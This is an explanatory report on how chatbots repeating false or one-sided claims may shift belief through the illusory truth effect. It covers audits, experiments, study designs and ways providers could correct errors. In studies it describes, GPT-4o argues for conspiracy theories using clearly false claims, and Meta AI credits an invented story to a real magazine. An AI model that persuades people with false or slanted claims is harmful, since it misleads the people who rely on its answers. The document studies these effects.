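NewsGuard's broader audits test how chatbots handle false claims that are already circulating, whether or not anyone planted them for AI. Ten chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, eleven chatbots did so more than 28% of the time, according to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

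Much of the rise in chatbots repeating falsehoods between 2024 and 2025 came from their answering questions they would once have refused. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, so the share of responses that corrected the false claim must also have risen, from about 51% to 65%.

Each NewsGuard audit uses only about ten false claims, and some of the prompts are deliberately difficult, so its rates don't estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that in a 2024 audit of Russian narratives, NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the narratives 31.75% of the time, including answers that added a warning.

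More recent tests found chatbots more resistant to false claims. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test done with NewsGuard, six chatbots debunked 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about US elections, and no model affirmed the claims in more than 4% of its answers.

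The difference may come from how much reliable information is available. Many articles correct old rumours about voting machines, but a story invented last week may appear only on the sites that invented it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Planting false claims should therefore work best on obscure subjects, but a model would repeat those claims to few people. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling its questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

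Even a question that few people ask can add to repetition. Someone who asks a chatbot why Ukraine bombed a monastery, when Russia had shelled it, has probably already met the false claim elsewhere. If the chatbot accepts the claim, its answer repeats it and may also seem to confirm it. A correction repeats the claim too, but says it is false. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues reviewed, statements marked as false when first shown later seemed slightly less true than new statements (average g = −0.18).

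A correction may be less useful when it comes late in an answer. NPR asked Meta AI about an invented story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. Anyone who stopped reading before then would have seen the claim again, this time credited to a respected magazine.

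### Questions with no agreed answer

For many questions about politics and values, an error rate can't show whether repetition helps or harms. A model could repeat only true claims and still favour one side through which ones it includes.

Suppose a proposed charge for driving into a city centre would reduce traffic and pay for buses, but would also take a larger share of income from poorer drivers and push some cars into nearby streets. If a model includes each benefit in 90% of its answers and each drawback in 30%, someone who asks twice has an 81% chance of seeing a given benefit both times, but only a 9% chance for a given drawback. Repetition would make the benefits seem truer, even though the answers contain no false claims.

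David Rand, who worked on two studies of political persuasion by AI, made a similar point about single conversations, saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to InsideHook's *What Effect Can AI Chatbots Have on Voters?*. Riesthuis and Woods found that recognising a statement as an opinion may protect readers against repetition, but every claim in the city example is a fact.

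The language of a question can also change which side a model favours. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the Chinese government's influence over the media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Repeated answers could therefore lead readers of different languages to believe different things.

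Measuring such a slant requires judging what a fair answer would contain. Forum AI concluded that 90% of the election answers it tested failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while 36% contained a factual error. Much of the gap presumably depends on Forum AI's standards for bias and sources, and another group could reasonably set different ones.

### The optimistic case

A widely used model can repeat a correction as easily as an error. If the model in the spinach example told 80% of the people who asked about iron that microwaving leaves it intact, the same arithmetic would give an average shift of 0.08 points towards the truth. Many of these people would never have looked for a fact-check, because they had no reason to think they needed one.

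Chatbots can also find corrections that users would be unlikely to find on their own. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only correction was in Turkish. A chatbot found the correction and summarised it for him. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, not from audited data.

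The comparison with search engines supports this case. NPR found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search results did, even though a search page passed if just one relevant link did more than repeat the claim. People who use chatbots in place of search may meet fewer unchallenged falsehoods. But taken together, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Many people read these summaries without choosing to use AI, so gains from chatbots do not guarantee a gain overall.

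A fact-checker's work may also reach more people through a model than through the original article. Wack and colleagues found that including fact-checks in training data can greatly improve models' answers about the claims they cover. But this doesn't always happen quickly or reliably. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false information about circulating claims even after it had published articles on them.

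## Has AI use already shifted beliefs across a population?

No study has shown that repeated AI answers have changed what a population believes, but none was well suited to detecting such a change. People seem to have picked up some of ChatGPT's vocabulary, and a single AI answer can change opinions in an experiment, but neither result shows that repetition has made a claim seem truer to the public.

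### Did ChatGPT's launch change human forecasts?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for a shift in beliefs on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast, which researchers can later compare with what happened.

Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. A forecast's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro concludes that the models act almost like a single forecaster.

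Part of this correlation is automatic, because every model's error subtracts the same outcome. Suppose two people pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 without reading the questions, and half of the events happen. The outcomes then have a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The models did better than random guessing, so this doesn't mean that 0.75 of their 0.77 correlation is automatic. But the figure alone is weak evidence of shared mistakes. A fairer test would analyse events that happened and events that didn't as two separate groups, because within each group every error is the forecast minus the same number. Spiro compares 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research rather than from these questions. The multiple-choice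 studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou are better evidence that models share errors.

To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each one, the study compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023, using the equation

change in community forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

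β₁ measures how far people moved towards the truth, as they should when news comes in. β₂ measures any further pull towards the models. It came out at 0.023 (p = 0.36), so if the models had rated an event 20 percentage points likelier than people did, people would have moved about half a point towards them. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, allows for anything from a movement of half a point away to one of 1.5 points towards the models.

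The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but the reported standard error implies that about 1,300 would be needed.

There are also reasons to expect little influence in this case:

- The second forecast could come as little as two months after the launch. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users by then, far fewer than it has now. In the United States, 49% of adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).
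- None of the three models existed yet. Forecasters could have consulted only older ones, which may have given different answers.
- Metaculus forecasters are experienced and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The community forecast is also a type of median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move.

The three models are also old now, so their errors may differ from those of current chatbots. Even a positive result would not have indicated that repetition was the cause, because a forecaster might have asked a model once and found its reasons convincing.

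Spiro also compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas. Before the launch, the errors matched closely (r = 0.87). Both groups overestimated the chance of events in technology, for example. Afterwards the match disappeared (r = −0.28). Spiro infers that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, which is plausible. But the change was not significant, and the later period had only 60 questions, six of them about health. The study also used one set of model errors for both periods, and most of the questions came from before the launch. People and models were therefore scored against more of the same outcomes in the earlier comparison, which could have made their errors look alike.

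If models mostly repeat errors that people already make, the models' influence will be hard to see in surveys. Many people would already have believed the errors before anyone asked a chatbot, and repetition might only keep that number from falling.

### ChatGPT's favourite words

The clearest population-wide change linked to AI output is in vocabulary. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes to test whether speakers had begun using words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had previously followed a similar trend.

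In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the launch (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Its use later fell below the estimate, after people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. Other words typical of AI writing, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than estimated. The rise in "delve" was weak across podcasts in general and absent in sports podcasts.

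An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused the change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

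Repetition is a likely cause, and Yakura and colleagues propose it as the mechanism. But people can adopt a word without believing anything new. The result shows that a model's word choices can spread to many people without their noticing. This makes it more plausible that claims could spread in a similar way, though the study didn't measure that. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech after 2022, but they leave open whether AI caused it.

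### Ideas in users' messages

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, came closer to measuring beliefs by studying what people write to chatbots. They used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The website that collected the conversations switched to new model versions on known dates, so they could check whether the trend changed at each switch.

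On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were significant.

Repetition could have contributed if users adopted ideas that the model kept giving them. But a new version may also have attracted different tasks, and people can write about an idea without believing it. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

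### Surveys and single encounters

Surveys show that people use and trust AI answers, but not how those answers have affected their beliefs. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), most respondents reported at least some trust in information from language models on a range of topics. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information relevant to their vote. Of the respondents who had, 47% said chatbots had influenced their perspective. Even honest answers to such questions are a poor measure of the illusory truth effect, because people seldom know why a claim feels true.

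Experiments can measure a change in belief directly, but most give people just one encounter:

- Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. A single AI summary moved attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed benefits worked better on people who knew less about the issue.
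- Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more accurate, by similar amounts. The researchers call the difference negligible, but their interval for it is wide enough to include a difference half as large as the effect of the research itself.
- Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The conversation changed how people's expectations affected their spending, but largely left their explanations of inflation as they were.

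Repetition across days or weeks can't explain these results, because each study took place in one session. But researchers using a survey could easily mistake a shift caused by one persuasive answer for an effect of repetition.

Comparing users of different chatbots would not solve this problem. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with language models changed people's views on a range of policies, but detected no significant difference between models on any of 12 topics. If all the major chatbots shift opinion in the same way, comparing their users will not reveal the shift, however large it is.

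### How could researchers detect a shift?

One option is to wait for a model update that changes an answer on a known date. Suppose a chatbot starts telling people on 1 June that microwaving spinach destroys its iron, while a rival chatbot does not. Researchers would survey users of both in May and again in September, then calculate

effect = change among the first chatbot's users − change among the rival's users.

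Subtracting the result for the rival's users removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a popular television programme about spinach. The remainder would still include the effects of trust and persuasion, so the researchers would also need to know who got the claim more than once. An update that adds a claim would be more useful than one that removes it, because people who have already heard a claim may still find it familiar for months.

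xAI's chatbot Grok is a real example of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok using the instructions that xAI had given it at different times. In May 2025, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In July, it said that evidence suggested the left had. By 11 July, updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right.

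Grok would still have been a difficult test because xAI reversed some of the changes within days, which left little time for repetition. Fortune (2025) was also reporting the rightward shift by 8 July, and news coverage could itself have changed opinions. An unnoticed change to an obscure factual answer would make a better test, but outsiders would have to discover it in time.

Researchers could also use the staggered release of an AI feature. Google introduced AI Overviews to US users on 14 May 2024 and expanded them internationally on 15 August, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). Surveys in several countries before and after both dates could have shown whether belief in a claim rose first where the summaries appeared first. Researchers can no longer collect answers from before the release, but a similar design could work for future features.

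These designs misclassify some people's exposure to AI. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used English Wikipedia as the group exposed to AI Overviews, although only about 40% of its traffic came from the United States. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT, notes that some Italians may have used virtual private networks to get around it. If an AI feature reaches 70% of one group and 20% of the other, the measured difference between the groups is half the true effect.

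A provider could avoid much of this problem by assigning users at random. The Washington Post did this before it launched AI answers in its search engine. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses data from 37,561 readers, some of whom saw an AI answer above the usual search results. Search companies routinely run such tests. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) used 12 of them to check a measure of whether people found what they wanted. A provider could follow such a test with a short survey about beliefs several weeks later.

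To isolate the effect of repetition, the provider would have to vary the second encounter with a claim rather than the first. It could pick a true but little-known claim and find users who have already received it once. When a later answer would repeat the claim, the software would omit it for a random half of those users. Both groups would have had the same first explanation, and nobody would receive a falsehood.

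Outsiders can run a simpler version. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension, which hid AI Overviews from a random group for two weeks. Most participants did not realise what had changed. The study measured clicks and satisfaction, but a similar extension could remove one claim from AI answers. It would not change what people read on their phones or in apps, so the two groups' exposure to the claim would differ less than intended.

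### How many people would a study need?

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level requires

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.37, the average effect in the laboratory | 115 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.034, the shift in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues | 13,600 |
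| 0.00185, if only 0.5% of people meet the claim twice | 4.6 million |

The last row multiplies the laboratory effect by the exposure model's estimate for a claim that people meet 0.1 times a year on average (0.005 × 0.37 = 0.00185). Even a study with 6,300 people per group would almost always miss a shift that small.

Asking people about the claim beforehand reduces the number needed per group from about 6,300 to 3,200 if their earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7. Comparing changes between users of two chatbots requires more people. If researchers survey different people before and after an update, they need about 12,600 in each of the four samples to detect an effect of 0.05.

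When a study compares places that got an AI model at different times, the number of places can matter more than the number of people surveyed. With only two countries, a food scare in one could look like an effect of AI, however many people the researchers survey. Using ten countries with different release dates would make such a coincidence less likely.

### What do only providers know?

Providers could make the study far smaller by identifying people who are about to see a claim again and enrolling only them. The study would then need 115 people per group to detect the average laboratory effect. It would need about 930 per group if the effect on a single claim were only 0.13 standard deviations, as the health experiment by Vellani and colleagues suggested it might be.

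Outsiders can't select people this way, because only the provider has a full record of who received which claim, how often and in what words. The provider also knows which model version wrote each answer, what information the chatbot had stored about the user, and which users were in earlier tests. Volunteers can share their chat histories, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a history may not show which model version or hidden instructions produced an answer.

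Even a provider's records don't show whether a user also heard the claim from a friend or another company's chatbot, and they show what users believe only when users happen to mention it. If a model's answers reach people through another company's app, the provider may have the text without knowing who read it. A study would therefore have to link conversation records to survey answers, with users' consent.

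## What can providers do about it?

A provider could probably help most by finding the false claims its model makes most often and correcting them in all its answers. It could also change individual answers, for example by asking users to judge whether a claim is true or marking it as doubtful. Psychologists have tested changes like these much more thoroughly than model-wide corrections. But some may help only people who already know something about the subject, and others require someone to know the claim is false.

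### Asking people to judge a claim

Repeating a statement has much less effect on people if they judged its truth when they first saw it. Ye and colleagues found an average effect size (g) of 0.10 after such a judgement (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23). The average was 0.42 after an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.47 after passive reading or listening. A chatbot could prompt users to judge an important claim by asking "Does that fit with what you know?" after it.

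The question may not help users who know nothing relevant. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had students rate either how true or how interesting statements were. The students then rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6, and a final quiz showed which facts each student knew. In one experiment, 68 students did everything in a single session, and in another, 89 students waited two days before the second ratings. The table shows how much repetition changed the ratings of false statements.

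| First task | Delay | Student knew the correct fact | Student did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | None | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | None | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Rating interest | Two days | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | Two days | −0.09 | +0.17 |

The two negative values were not significantly different from zero. Judging truth first removed the effect for falsehoods that students could check from memory, but did not reduce it for other falsehoods. Going by these results, the woman in the spinach example would benefit from judging truth first only if she had learned that iron is an element.

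Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, Bell and colleagues used claims about invented brands, which nobody could have known about, and the effect still disappeared if people judged the truth of the claims on first seeing them. Isenbart and Nadarevic, in *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, call this early judgment the only change to the standard experiment that reliably prevents the effect. They tested whether people stick to their first rating, or whether the experiment makes them sceptical of familiar statements, but neither idea explained their results.

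It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. Ye and colleagues say it lasts about two days, but one study they cite, by Brashier and colleagues, found that the protection for known facts was still there after two days. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect of repetition ten minutes after people had judged the statements, but found one after a week. A question in March might therefore not protect the woman in May.

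Asking people to rate a claim's accuracy when they first see it also works outside Western countries. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this method with COVID-19 headlines on 997 people in India, 1,184 in the Philippines and 239 professional content moderators. Repetition made false headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated the headlines for interest, but not to people who had first rated them for accuracy. Each experiment took place in one session.

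Any company that runs a chatbot could add such a question, and users can ask it themselves. Ordinary chatbot answers don't include one. If every answer did, users would probably soon ignore it. People also tend to consult a chatbot about things they don't know, which is when the question may help least.

### General warnings

ChatGPT and several other chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice is easy to add but may do little to reduce the illusory truth effect. In the data that Ye and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.34 when researchers warned people before the exposure phase that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not. For warnings before the test phase, the average was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without. Neither difference was significant after adjusting for other features of the studies.

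This comparison could easily miss a real benefit from warnings. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants had been warned before the exposure phase, and they had excluded studies designed to test ways of reducing the effect. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (*Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, 2020) provide better evidence because they compared people with and without a warning in the same experiments. The effect was more than twice as large without a warning, and the difference persisted for three to six days. But people in an experiment read the warning just before the statements, whereas a regular chatbot user may have seen the same small notice hundreds of times.

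Warning users after they have read a false claim may not work. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, reports experiments by the psychologist John Petrocelli and colleagues. They told some students that the writer of a list of statements had included lies, and others that the writer had no regard for the truth. Repetition had less effect on students who learned this before reading, in both groups. Students who learned it only afterwards corrected their judgements of the liar's statements, but repetition still made the indifferent writer's statements seem truer to them. A model's false claims aren't lies, so telling users later that "some answers may have been unreliable" might have little effect. The experiments did not involve AI.

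General warnings also weaken the effect of repetition on belief in true claims. In the earlier example of 90 true claims and 10 false ones, a warning that halved the effect would reduce the rise in belief in the false claims from 5 percentage points to 2.5, but also cut the gain in average accuracy from 4 points to 2. Asking people to judge every claim would have the same drawback, unless it also led them to use what they know.

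### Signals that a particular claim is false

A provider can avoid this drawback by marking only the false claims. Psychologists use the term "veracity cue" for anything shown with a statement that signals whether the statement is true. The *Supplementary Information* to Ye, Attali and colleagues' meta-analysis gives separate averages for five kinds of cue that marked statements as false during or soon after the exposure phase.

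| Cue that the statement is false | Effect sizes | Average g (95% interval) | Difference from no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) | – |
| Label, such as "false" | 5 | 0.27 (−0.03 to 0.57) | 0.04 |
| Hedge, such as "it is unlikely that" | 10 | 0.01 (−0.27 to 0.29) | −0.57 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.21 (−0.44 to 0.02) | −0.73 |
| Immediate feedback | 2 | −0.58 (−1.12 to −0.04) | −0.91 |
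| Delayed feedback | 7 | −0.90 (−1.31 to −0.50) | −1.12 |

The last column shows differences from statements without a cue, according to the supplement, although the main article presents them as the effect sizes themselves. A hedge therefore cancelled the effect of repetition but did not reverse it. The differences don't match what you get by subtracting the averages, probably because the analysis also adjusts for other features of the studies. The article lists 7 effect sizes for hedges, while the supplement lists 10. The supplement is probably right, because its figures add up to the article's total of 40 false cues.

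Feedback worked best, perhaps because it told people directly that a statement was false. Delayed feedback sometimes came at the start of the test phase, so people had little time to forget it. But all these averages come from few results, and the one for immediate feedback comes from only two.

The weak result for labels may depend on their wording. Ye and colleagues cite research in which labelling claims "disputed" by fact-checkers had little effect, while labelling them "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect. Bell and colleagues found that later truth ratings did not differ significantly between claims labelled "Advertising" and claims labelled "Study". A reader may forget a label and still find the claim familiar.

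The researchers in these experiments knew which statements were false. A provider that knows a claim is false should normally stop its model from making it rather than label it. Labels and feedback are more useful when a user brings up a false claim or when the provider corrects an earlier answer.

Hedges are a partial exception, because a model can hedge when it is merely uncertain. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and a model hedges 8 of those and 9 of the 90 true ones. Only 2 of the 83 unhedged claims are false, so the hedges are informative. But 9 of the 17 hedged claims are true, and readers may believe these less than they should. They may also trust the two unhedged false claims more. Brashier and colleagues cite a study in which marking some fake news as false made unmarked stories seem more accurate.

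A model's uncertainty is least useful for finding systematic errors. One way to detect uncertainty is to ask the model the same question ten times and see whether the answers disagree. This works for chance errors, but it can't distinguish a false claim that appears in nine of the ten answers from a true claim that appears just as often.

### Finding the errors that reach the most people

A provider could look for systematic errors by auditing claims instead of whole answers. A language model would split a large sample of answers into claims and group those with the same meaning. The provider could then rank the claims by

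expected false answers = answers to the question × claim rate × probability that the claim is false.

Some invented figures show how the ranking would work.

| Claim | Answers a year | Claim rate | Probability that it is false | Expected false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwaving spinach destroys its iron | 1,000,000 | 80% | 95% | 760,000 |
| A deadline for registering to vote | 200,000 | 60% | 50% | 60,000 |
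| A minor poet's year of birth | 2,000 | 100% | 90% | 1,800 |

The provider might still check the deadline first, since a mistake could keep people from voting. If it was mainly concerned with the illusory truth effect, it could instead count how many people had received each claim more than once.

Sorting this much text is feasible, because OpenAI already has a language model classify a million messages a month by purpose. Estimating which claims are false is harder. Reference works, user complaints, fact-checkers' articles and other companies' models could help, but people would have to check the claims at the top of the list. At half an hour per claim, 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

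Whether auditing a model's most common claims is worthwhile depends on how large a share of its output they make up. If a model made a million different claims equally often, checking 1,000 would cover 0.1% of the claims users read. If the second most common claim appeared half as often as the first, the third most common a third as often, and so on, checking the top 1,000 would cover about 52%. Providers could use their records to see which pattern is closer to what their models produce. Very common claims are probably true more often than obscure ones, so the audit would catch a smaller share of the errors than of the claims.

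Outsiders can run audits too, as Full Fact did, but they have to guess what users ask and how often. A provider could rank claims this way without telling anyone, so it is unclear whether any do.

### Correcting an error in every answer

Once a provider has found an error, it has several ways to remove it:

- **Change the standing instructions** that the model receives with every question. This is quick and cheap, but there is room for only so many corrections, and each one may affect unrelated answers. xAI moved Grok's political answers within days by changing its instructions.
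- **Change the search results** that the model uses. This helps only if the error comes from the web, and the false claim may return through another site, as the Pravda network's claims did in Copilot.
- **Check every draft answer** against a list of known errors before the user sees it. This adds cost and delay to each answer, and the check has to recognise paraphrases. It is unclear whether any large provider does this for ordinary factual errors.
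- **Train the model further.** This can remove the error without a reminder in every conversation, but it takes longer and may change other answers.

A general instruction to be accurate can also help. Costello and colleagues tested one on AI models that argued for conspiracy theories. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8% of its checkable claims were clearly false. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, and 5.9% of its checkable claims were clearly false. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it.

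But such an instruction works only if the model can tell which claims are accurate. If the same mistake affects both its answers and its judgement of them, the instruction won't correct it. Accurate claims can also mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories, by 5.1 points with the instruction and 11.5 without it.

After any correction, the provider would need to measure again how often the model makes the claim, using many wordings of the question. It could not correct every copy of the error, because other companies may still use an older version of the model, people who have downloaded a model keep the version they have, and articles based on the old answers stay online.

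A provider that wrongly "corrected" a true claim would mislead all its users at once, and a government or the provider's owner could press for changes that suit them. A public list of corrections, with reasons and dates, would let outsiders check them, much as Wikipedia's page histories do. The list would cost little to maintain, though it would also draw attention to the model's mistakes.

### Telling people who have already received the claim

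Corrections can undo a recent false belief. After AI models had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points after the original conversation and fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending almost 6 points below where it started. Ye and colleagues write that, on current evidence, repeating a false claim to correct it does not generally strengthen belief in it.

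These participants received the correction within minutes and as part of a study, so they had little chance to ignore it. A provider would often be correcting a claim that users had read weeks earlier and might have heard elsewhere since. Brashier and colleagues note that people often continue to believe misinformation after a correction.

The chatbot that made the mistake may be a good choice to correct it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, participants got a correction from that chatbot, from an "expert" chatbot or from a web page. Belief in the claim fell by 2.8, 3.0 and 2.6 points respectively on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups.

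People whose chatbot had corrected itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction does not damage a chatbot's credibility. However, they measured trust only at the end, so it may have fallen in all three groups, but less in the self-correction group. Higher trust could also do harm by making people more likely to believe the chatbot's next mistake.

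A provider could add a note to the old conversation, send the user a message, or have the chatbot mention the correction the next time the user opens it. The correction should name the claim and explain what is wrong with it, since a vague warning given later may not work. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 systematic errors, the average user would get about ten notices a year if the provider corrected them all, which seems bearable.

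The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. To find who received a wrong answer, the provider has to keep and search people's conversations, including those about their health. Some users would reasonably give up a correction about spinach to avoid that. A provider could limit notices to mistakes that might cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, and let users opt out. Only the provider, or a company that runs its own app on the model, can send these notices. It is unclear whether any large chatbot provider notifies users about individual factual errors.

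### A false claim found after ten million answers

Suppose a chatbot answered ten million questions about iron in vegetables over the past year, and 90% of its answers included the claim that microwaving spinach destroys its iron. Six million people asked once, and two million asked twice. If the two answers to the same person are independent, someone who asked twice had a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of getting the claim both times.

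| Times a person received the claim | People |
|---|---|
| Never | 620,000 |
| Once | 5,760,000 |
| Twice | 1,620,000 |

Altogether, 7.38 million people received the claim. The estimates in earlier sections suggest that repetition might raise the share of people who lean towards "true" from 50% to somewhere between 55% and 64%. Among the 1.62 million who received the claim twice, that would be roughly 80,000 to 230,000 more people leaning towards "true". Many more may believe the claim because they trusted the first answer. If that answer convinced one recipient in ten, that would be about 740,000 people.

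The first step is to stop the model from making the claim. At the current rate, each day of delay adds almost 25,000 false answers. If the correction reduces the claim rate to 2%, 200,000 of the next ten million answers will include the claim, instead of nine million.

Correcting the answer does nothing for past recipients unless they ask again. Suppose a quarter of them do and get the corrected answer. That leaves about 5.5 million people who haven't seen it. If the provider can still identify 70% of them, and 30% of those identified read its notice, it will reach about 1.2 million more. The remaining 4.4 million, or 59% of all recipients, will never hear from the provider that the claim was false.

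Finding the error sooner would help far more than improving the notice. Even if everyone who could be identified read the notice, about 1.7 million recipients would still miss the correction. If an audit had found the error after 100,000 answers, only 90,000 answers would have contained it.

### Showing when sources share an origin

Three links under an answer can look like three independent sources even if two of the pages copied the third. A chatbot could group such links under a note such as "All three pages rely on the same article."

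Search companies and chatbot providers could detect some of these connections by looking for copied text and shared citations. A provider could also check whether a page closely matches its own model's earlier answers, which outsiders can't do. This check would miss answers from other companies' models, and searching past conversations for matches would again affect privacy.

The wording would need care because a provider can show that two pages share a source, but failing to find a connection does not prove that they are independent. A page whose author used a chatbot without saying so might pass every check, and calling it "independent" would make the problem worse. Yousif and colleagues found that people often fail to allow for a shared source, so readers may also need an explanation of why it matters. Many AI answers already include links, but it is unclear whether any provider groups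 them by origin.

### Would more varied answers help?

Rewording an answer would not help, because a paraphrase still repeats the claim. Models already vary their wording, and more variety might do harm by hiding that the answers come from the same model.

Varying the facts would reduce the claim rate of a systematic error, but it would also make correct answers rarer. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right for 90% of questions. To add variety, the provider makes it give its second choice 20% of the time. When the preferred answer is right, the second choice must be wrong. When the preferred answer is wrong, suppose the second choice is right 30% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 90% to

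0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 72.6%.

The change might not even reduce the repetition of falsehoods. If users ask every question twice, the original model repeats a false claim for 10% of questions. The varied model does so for

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2² = 10.3%.

The model repeats its old errors less often, but sometimes gives the same wrong second-choice answer twice. Choosing a different wrong answer each time would avoid this repetition, but users would still get many more errors.

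Variety is more useful when a question has no agreed answer. If the model in the earlier example of a city-centre driving charge mentioned the drawbacks as often as the benefits, repetition would make both sides' arguments about equally familiar. The answers would be longer, and someone would have to decide which questions are contested and which views deserve space. Several providers say they want their models to treat political disputes even-handedly. In the spinach example, the same approach would give a false claim equal standing with a true one.

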